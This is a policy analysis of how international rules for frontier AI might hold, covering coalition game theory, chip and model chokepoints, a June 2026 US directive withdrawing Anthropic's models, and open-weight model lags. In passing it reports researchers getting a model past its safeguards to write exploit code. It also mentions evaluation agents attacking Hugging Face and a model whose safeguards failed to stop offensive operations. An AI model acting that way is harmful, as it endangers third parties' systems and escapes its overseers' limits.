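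(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

by leaving, which is positive for every group larger than three.

A group of three would achieve some of the possible gain in restraint if there are few developers, and very little if there are many. With five developers, total restraint is 5 units without an agreement, 11 with a group of three, and 25 if everyone joins, so the group adds 6 of a possible 20 units. With ten developers, it still adds only 6 units, of a possible 90.

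In the repeated game described earlier, larger groups were easier to sustain if members saw breaches quickly, because a single breach ended all cooperation. Here the remaining members just adjust to having one fewer. Barrett also analyses a repeated game, but allows only punishments that members wouldn't want to renegotiate after a breach, and he is just as pessimistic about that version. Optimists and pessimists about group size therefore disagree largely about how harshly members would really punish a cheater.

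Penalties can make a larger group stable, but they must grow with the group. In the example, the penalty must exceed 1.5 to keep a group of four together, 4 for a group of five, and 31.5 for a group of ten. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers trade restrictions as a penalty but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate but linked agreements on individual gases, an approach similar to the proposal to begin with narrow rules on AI.

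Members could also pay others to join. When a fourth developer joins a group of three, the original members gain 2.5 each and the newcomer loses 1.5, which they could cover by paying 0.5 each. But even with these payments, any one of the original members would gain 2 by leaving and letting the others continue, so payments work only if the payers are already committed.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) confirms that much larger groups can hold together if the cost of each extra unit of restraint rises more and more slowly. But such groups may achieve almost nothing. In one example, 23 out of 100 countries form a stable group, and each cuts emissions by about 10⁻⁶⁵ of the amount that would be best for the world. Countries join because their entry makes the others do far more. When the 23rd joins, each existing member multiplies its cuts by 130. No country can cut more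 than all of its emissions, so for each new member to have an effect like that, a group well short of 100 must be cutting almost nothing.

### Easy rules and good records

A group that does so little can still have an excellent record of keeping its rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this point about treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their agreements with little enforcement. Two of those scholars, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, limited state capacity or changes outside a government's control. They recommended greater transparency and better ways of settling disputes, rather than punishment.

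Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but explain it differently. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. They give the analogy of a school board member who hears few mistakes from an orchestra after a cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music. To allow for this, they measure the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

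Their tariff example shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and they value each year at 95% of the year before. As the required tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. The threat of only two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

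Kept promises are weak evidence that the group will hold together unless the promises changed what AI companies did. A company that would have tested its models for dangerous capabilities anyway loses little by promising to do so. If every signatory followed the White House Accord for years, that would be little evidence that they would keep an agreement to slow down. It would be stronger evidence if they kept a rule when a rival was about to overtake them.

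This argument shows that good compliance with easy rules can't establish that demanding rules would succeed, but it doesn't prove that demanding rules must fail. Easy rules can also be valuable. Downs and colleagues allow that a treaty may bring large benefits while requiring little of its members, and an agreement to give early warning of dangerous AI incidents might be such a treaty. Whether easy rules are enough depends on the danger. They might reduce accidents that companies already want to avoid, but they are unlikely to prevent a race in which competitors would give up a lot by holding back.

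### Whether a crisis could change the incentives

Wilkinson and colleagues expect competition to block demanding rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They argue that durable international regimes are more often created after failures than in anticipation of them, and cite the nuclear safety conventions adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A crisis can concentrate authority and weaken those who would normally veto a rule. But this opportunity doesn't last, so governments need to have institutions and draft agreements ready beforehand.

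The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits their argument best. It hit all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act immediately. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum and agreed on stricter bank capital rules, known as Basel III.

The other two cases had weaker results. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to little or no durable system for handling similar threats. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization couldn't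 enforce its advice.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, experts already have authority in the affected field, and institutions for coordination exist. Their cases support this narrower claim better than the idea that regimes generally need a crisis. Only one of the three produced a strong international regime, and the paper doesn't compare them systematically with agreements reached in calmer times. One of its own examples, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of industrial gases, is such an agreement. The United States led the drafting, which was complete years before enough governments were ready to support the amendment, and the paper mentions no sudden disaster that changed their position.

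An AI crisis might not meet these conditions. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable cause, but it hit one company and came nowhere near harming the major powers equally. Promises to admit evaluators, the hotline between Washington and Beijing, and the White House Accord all followed within about three months. None of them limits how fast anyone develops AI or penalizes a company that breaks its word. The attack was a much smaller shock than the kind the argument describes, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that a frightening incident can produce new commitments without making members accept burdensome ones.

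Their argument also depends on governments and companies still being able to learn from a disaster after it happens. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, the disaster ends the game, so there is no later round in which to adopt better rules.

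## The case that control of chips and models, more than agreement, keeps rules in force

A developer that depends on foreign chips has a reason to accept the supplier's terms even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects its rivals to cheat. Some people therefore expect control of the supply chain to produce lasting rules, even without a disaster or competitors changing their minds. They think a safety rule for frontier AI will hold as long as someone is able and willing to deny rule-breakers an input they need.

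The strength of that threat depends on how soon a rule-breaker can replace the input. Suppose a developer gains g a year by breaking a rule and cares about the next H years. If the supplier cuts it off, it loses l a year until it finds a substitute, which takes T years. If p is the chance that the supplier acts, the developer does better to keep the rule when

plT > gH.

With g = 1, l = 4 and H = 6, a supplier that is certain to act can deter the breach if finding a substitute takes more than 18 months. If the supplier acts only half the time, finding a substitute must take more than three years. At a quarter of the time, it must take more than six years, which is beyond the developer's horizon, so the threat no longer deters the breach. The view therefore depends on how hard the inputs are to replace and on whether the people who control them will use that control to protect safety rules.

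### Power over other people's options

The distinction between relational and structural influence comes from the British political economist Susan Strange. In *States and Markets* (1988), she defined relational power as A's power to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Structural power is the power to decide how things are done, by shaping the frameworks in which states, companies and people deal with one another.

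Strange argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, finance and knowledge. Control of chip manufacturing is power over production, and control of the most capable models is largely power over knowledge. She thought each area supported the others and none always came first, which helps explain why no member of the leading group can dictate terms on everything. The United States has authority over most chips and models, but China dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need.

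Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), explain how states can gain such power from networks that companies built for profit. Networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect.

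One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman stress that a state with such a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners comply. They also expect targets to look for ways around a hub once a state has used it against them.

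### Why chips are the usual lever

Compute is easier for outsiders to control than anything else a developer needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold, and very few companies can supply the best chips. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Regulators can also count chips and measure their performance, which allows them to write rules with numerical thresholds.

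Sastry and colleagues think governments could use compute to see who is building what, to decide who gets resources, and to enforce rules. For enforcement, they discuss chips that can't connect into large clusters, and chips that run a risky training job only if several parties approve. If those parties were governments, no single one could waive the rule. But both kinds of chip were still ideas when they wrote, and governments currently rely mainly on export licences.

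Several governments have authority over the chokepoints. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. TSMC is subject to Taiwanese law and SK Hynix to South Korean law. The United States can regulate all three indirectly, because its export rules also cover certain foreign goods made with American technology.

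The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and since September 2023 it has also required export licences for the most advanced of the company's older machines. It acted after American lobbying, although it presents these as its own decisions about Dutch security. If the Dutch had refused, the United States could have restricted the American parts in ASML's machines, but it would have risked a rupture with an ally whose product nobody else makes. Control of a chokepoint can therefore require agreement too, as Western governments learned from their export controls during the Cold War. The United States now tries to organise friendly suppliers through Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the chip supply chain. Controlling supply is still easier to agree on than a general set of rules, because only the suppliers need to agree.

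### How access leaks

Chinese developers have got around American chip controls in several ways, including smuggling and buying through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that its licence requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement dated from November 2023 but had become ambiguous when the Trump administration rolled back the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip controls from the end of the Biden administration.

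Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through such subsidiaries. The number is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a large leak occurred while the licence requirement was legally in force. The article also warns that these subsidiaries might be able to order advanced chips directly from TSMC, because BIS hadn't made clear whether it was enforcing the checks TSMC must carry out on its customers.

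Better training methods weaken chip controls even if no chips get past them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer that lost nine tenths of its compute could regain its earlier capability through efficiency alone in a little over two years. Across the plausible range, this would take between about one and a half and four years.

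The leading developers benefit from the same methods, so chip controls can preserve their lead even though they can't permanently keep a capability from others. That lead matters a lot in military competition. But a rule against helping hackers depends more on when the first careless developer acquires the capability, and chip controls only delay that.

### The rule on rented compute

BIS's November rule on rented compute applies to suppliers that know a data centre will use their chips to serve a company based in China or another listed country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one site or across linked sites that share work.

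This unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year and take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold South Korea and China both use to identify the largest models. A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power for experiments and small models without triggering the rule. In November, Chinese developers were renting about 1,600 times the limit abroad in total.

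The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts giving a Chinese company this much compute, its operator needs authorization. Operators who already do so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule's effect therefore won't be clear until 2027.

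The export rules give BIS information as well as control. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, regulators presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, although recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month.

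It is less clear that American law allows all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government. The United States clearly has the hub that Farrell and Newman describe, but a court could decide that the government lacks the legal power to use it this way.

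### What companies can withhold

Governments depend on AI developers for much of what they know about frontier models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to give American government testers early access to its models and safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and provide compute for their research. This should improve the government's testing, but it also means officials rely on a company they are meant to oversee for access, expertise and some of their compute.

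Developers also decide who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, and so it chose whose systems would become safer first. It released a later version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks and didn't have the new version.

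A developer that keeps its model on its own or rented servers can cut off a customer within hours and monitor what customers do. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5 users for 30 days to detect attempts to misuse the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up both powers.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far this leverage goes. Anthropic wanted extra limits on military use of its models. Fortune (2026) reports that after contract talks broke down, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other providers. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yet the government still relied on the company, whose engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos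 in operations against foreign adversaries. The dispute went to court, and by July neither side had given way.

The following table sets out the main sources of influence. The speeds are approximate.

| Source of influence | Who holds it | How they use it | How fast it works | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML and the Dutch government, under American pressure | Refusing to supply China's chip factories | Years | Chinese machine makers, slowly |
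| Advanced chips | Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix, with the US government | Export licences | Months to years | Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries, Chinese chips, efficient training |
| Rented compute | Cloud companies, with the US government | Licences based on who the customer is | Weeks to months | Hidden ownership, small unlinked sites, legal challenges |
| Access to closed models | Developers, and the US government through them | Suspending customers or countries | Hours | Rival and open-weight models, within months |
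| Release decisions and expertise | Developers | Choosing who tests or uses a model first | Immediately | Rival releases, better government testers |
| Government contracts | The US government | Excluding a supplier | Weeks to months | Private customers, agencies' need for the product |
| Rare earths | China | Export restrictions | Weeks to months | New mines and processing plants, over years |

The fastest kinds of influence tend to be the easiest to escape. In the example at the start of this section, a developer that was cut off lost 4 a year. Suppose a customer could replace a closed American model within seven months, the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Even if the supplier was certain to cut it off, the customer would have to lose access worth more than 10 a year to be deterred from a breach worth 1 a year for six years. Suspending a model can therefore stop something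 quickly, but it is a poor way to uphold a rule for years. Withholding chip-making machines takes effect more slowly but is better suited to upholding a rule over that time.

### The June 2026 directive

The most direct test of this view came in June 2026, when the US government had a frontier model withdrawn within hours and later obtained promises from its developer.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

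At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's account, carried in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reports that he required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the restriction applied even to its own foreign employees.

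Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence without the department first writing a general rule. Lawyers at Mayer Brown examine his authority in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

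Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. The intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

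Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also had doubts. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, they asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 act, whether other available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

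Anthropic reported that in its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a capability they could get elsewhere, including from China.

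The directive also took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the European Union only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump put its chances at zero, according to a newspaper report cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported for Reuters in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that G7 leaders at a summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

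The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Partners outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5.

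In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. According to DW, Lutnick's final letter listed the company's commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

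The threat may have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer whose release worried the government. The directive put relational pressure on Anthropic, and it also changed the conditions under which competitors would release future models, without the government having to send each of them a letter.

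The episode is good evidence that a government can stop the release of a closed model almost immediately. It is much weaker evidence that this power keeps rules in force, because Anthropic hadn't broken one. The government's testing scheme, which Trump had created by executive order ten days earlier, was voluntary, and developers had no common standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic responded to the government's power, but developers and officials still need to agree on what they are trying to prevent.

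### Denying access does not make developers careful

A government that blocks a model's release leaves the developer free to keep training it and using it internally. Chatham House makes this point about the June directive, noting that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of frontier models. The attack on Hugging Face a month later came from agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so restricting OpenAI's customers would not have prevented it.

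Chip controls are even less connected to safety. The November rule requires a licence based on who owns a company and how much compute it rents, so a Chinese developer that tested every model thoroughly would need the same licence as one that tested nothing. The rule may make dangerous models rarer in China, but it gives developers there no reason to take more care. The United States could change this by offering chips to companies that accept safety tests. It would then need someone to check the tests, and China's resistance to inspection would again be an obstacle.

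Denying developers chips might also make some of them less careful. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that knows it is behind takes fewer precautions to catch up. Total risk could still fall, because a developer with fewer chips usually builds less capable models. A longer American lead could also give American companies time to improve their safeguards, though chip controls don't require them to use it that way.

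Denial therefore works best for rules that forbid something visible, such as supplying a particular model to one group of customers. It works much less well for rules that require skill and honesty, such as a promise to test a model properly. Anthropic's improved classifier came from two weeks of work with government experts. Lutnick could make that work urgent, but he couldn't have specified the result in advance.

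### When the hub state doesn't want the rule

The United States has changed its chip export policy several times. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse licences with case-by-case review. The guidance on subsidiaries followed in May, and the stricter rule on rented compute in November. A Chinese developer who saw these changes would reasonably expect any particular restriction to be temporary.

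China can also retaliate against export restrictions. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by those already on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended its restrictions, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, six weeks after issuing it, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). In the formula above, a threat of retaliation lowers p, the chance that the supplier will act, even if its control of the input hasn't changed.

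Sometimes the hub state opposes a safety limit. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were safety rules of a kind, and the Pentagon used its buying power against them. In June a national security directive went further, instructing agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The same kind of leverage that made Anthropic strengthen its safeguards can also make a company remove safeguards, so relying on chokepoints means relying on the judgement of whoever controls them at the time.

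Their best answer is to put the power into law. During the shutdown, Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Officials would then need a safety reason to act, and a new administration couldn't reverse the policy with a letter. But a statute still needs officials who will enforce it. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026, acknowledging in the November rule that nobody had ever enforced it.

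### The cost to allies

Responding to the June shutdown, the European Commission objected that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. It also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed more control over its own technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In a July plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission conceded that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

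The shutdown also worked against a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to sell packages of American chips, software and models to allies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out the conflict, and Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the programme already faced frustration with American technology companies and a growing desire for independence. A country that buys the whole package also gives Washington more ways to cut it off.

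Europeans disagree about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, quoted in The Decoder, wants joint European investment on the scale of the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. Such guarantees seem safer, since the June directive overrode Anthropic's contracts with its customers.

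None of this has weakened American control much so far. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that European businesses still mostly choose American models and cloud services because they perform better. It cites an EU estimate that the bloc depends on foreign providers for more than 80% of its key digital products and services. Building alternatives would require data centres and electricity that Europe doesn't have, so American leverage over European users should last for years, even if they resent it.

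The harm could appear sooner in areas where the United States needs help. The June directive cut off foreign users, including allied safety institutes, and Chatham House argues that this weakens the evidence about dangerous models and the trust that governments would need in a crisis. Chip controls depend on allies even more. The Netherlands, an EU member, uses export licences to keep ASML's best machines out of China. If Dutch companies had just lost access to American models without warning, their government would find it harder to justify giving up ASML's sales to China at Washington's request.

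## The case that rules made by a few fail without the many

Most safety rules for frontier AI will at some point need help from governments that had no part in writing them. Some people therefore doubt that a small group can make lasting rules. They argue that a state that had no say in a rule has less reason to enforce it. They also argue that developers outside the group may soon build equally capable models, which would make the group's agreement matter much less.

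These arguments imply different remedies. If consent is the problem, the group should bring in countries such as Kenya and Singapore, which don't lead in frontier AI but whose officials might have to apply the rules. If entry is the problem, it should bring in every developer close to the frontier, now mostly a few Chinese companies.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations in New York. Its 22 initial endorsers, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

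The endorsers want mandatory tests of models before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes.

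None of this is binding. Hindustan Times points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and the institution. The leaders also did not ask for slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the original list of endorsers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. South Korea and Taiwan, home to SK Hynix and TSMC, were also absent. Apart from ASML's machines and access to the European market, the endorsers control little that a frontier developer would struggle to replace.

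The absent governments don't all oppose international oversight. Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed an international organisation to keep a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models, according to *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект* on the Bulgarian site Таралеж.

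The endorsers also want more regulation than the leading group has accepted. They asked for mandatory testing eight days before American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. If these countries weaken a safety rule, it will probably be because the rule limits their access to AI rather than because they find testing too strict. They insist in their statement that stronger oversight shouldn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and a rule that withholds models from foreigners would widen it.

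Macron made that objection in June, after Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. Acting without other states' consent can therefore encourage new AI developers, because a state that fears exclusion has more reason to fund its own.

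### Where consent matters

The UN estimate that a hundred states had joined none of the main AI initiatives comes from its advisory body on AI, for which Chesterman was the principal researcher. The estimate is good evidence that most countries had little say in the early rules. It only weakly supports the claim that the rules will fail as a result, because most of the world's advanced chips are in a few countries and most of the hundred states have had nothing to enforce.

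Outsiders' consent matters more when they have to enforce the rules. The November rule on rented compute depends on knowing who owns the customers of data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Suppliers can ask for this information, but local officials keep the company registers and decide how hard to look for hidden owners. A government that never agreed to the rule and sees it as American trade policy can do the minimum without breaking a promise.

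Developers can also avoid a rule by moving to a country that doesn't enforce it, and one such country may be enough. Suppose 20 countries could host a developer, and each has a 95% chance of enforcing the rule, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 enforce it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If consulting these countries raised each one's chance to 99%, the chance that all 20 enforce it would rise to 82%. But if only three countries had enough chips and electricity to host a frontier developer, the chance that all three enforce it would be 86% even at 95% each. Wide consent is therefore less important for rules about training the largest models, which few countries can host, than for rules about using models that people can run almost anywhere.

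China's objection also matters because China can reject a rule and keep building frontier models. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. This position suits a government whose companies face American chip controls, but recent proposals have given it grounds for complaint. One is the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June. According to a Reuters report in Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, the scheme would let partners use American models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals like China. Another is Amodei's plan, under which companies in democracies would agree on standards before their governments negotiate with China. Beijing would probably demand changes to those standards before enforcing them, because its competitors would have written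 them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The argument about entry depends on how long a new capability stays within the group. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that open models trailed closed ones by more than six months, though some were only three months behind in certain capabilities. Chinese models trail American ones by a similar margin, seven months on average, although that comparison isn't limited to open-weight models.

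In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 got on average just over halfway through a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model of early 2026 could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind the best public models at this kind of task.

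The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An open-weight model can therefore be close behind closed models at breaking into a weakly defended network and much further behind at attacking well-protected software. Kimi K3's score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

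The British and American institutes could not delay the release of Kimi K3 because neither has authority over its Chinese developer, Moonshot. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July the institutes reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive operations.

Running Kimi K3 takes far less hardware than training it did. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 H100s. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Eighteen chips is also far below the limit in the November rule, so chip controls that slow down training such a model do little to stop people from using it once it is public.

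### What a short lag does to a rule that delays release

Suppose the leading developers agree to withhold each new model from the public for a fixed period, while selected organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The public then gets the capability when that period ends or when an equally capable open-weight model appears, whichever comes first. If the open-weight model normally appears four to seven months after the closed one, a three-month delay works as intended, but a twelve-month delay keeps the capability from the public for only four to seven months.

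This assumes that open-weight developers don't need access to the closed model to catch up. They may in fact learn from it once it is public, for instance by training their own models on its answers. Let s be the share of the delay that is passed on to them, so that the open-weight model appears after L + sD months. For any s below 1, the rule achieves its full delay only if

D ≤ L/(1 − s).

The table gives the number of months before the public has the capability.

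| Agreed delay | Lag of 4 months, s = 0 | Lag of 7 months, s = 0 | Lag of 4 months, s = 0.5 | Lag of 7 months, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 24 months | 4 | 7 | 16 | 19 |

The value of s is uncertain, but it matters a great deal for long delays. The leading group can hold back the whole field for a year or more if open-weight developers depend heavily on closed models, but if those developers work independently, restricting the group's own releases will delay the field by a few months at most.

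For preventing misuse, the release of the open-weight model usually matters more than that of the closed one, since nobody can suspend the open-weight model's users. If s is zero, the rule doesn't delay the open-weight model, and the rule's value depends on how much defenders fix before that model arrives. Four to seven months may be enough for the companies behind major browsers and operating systems, but it is probably too short for hospitals and utilities with old equipment they rarely update.

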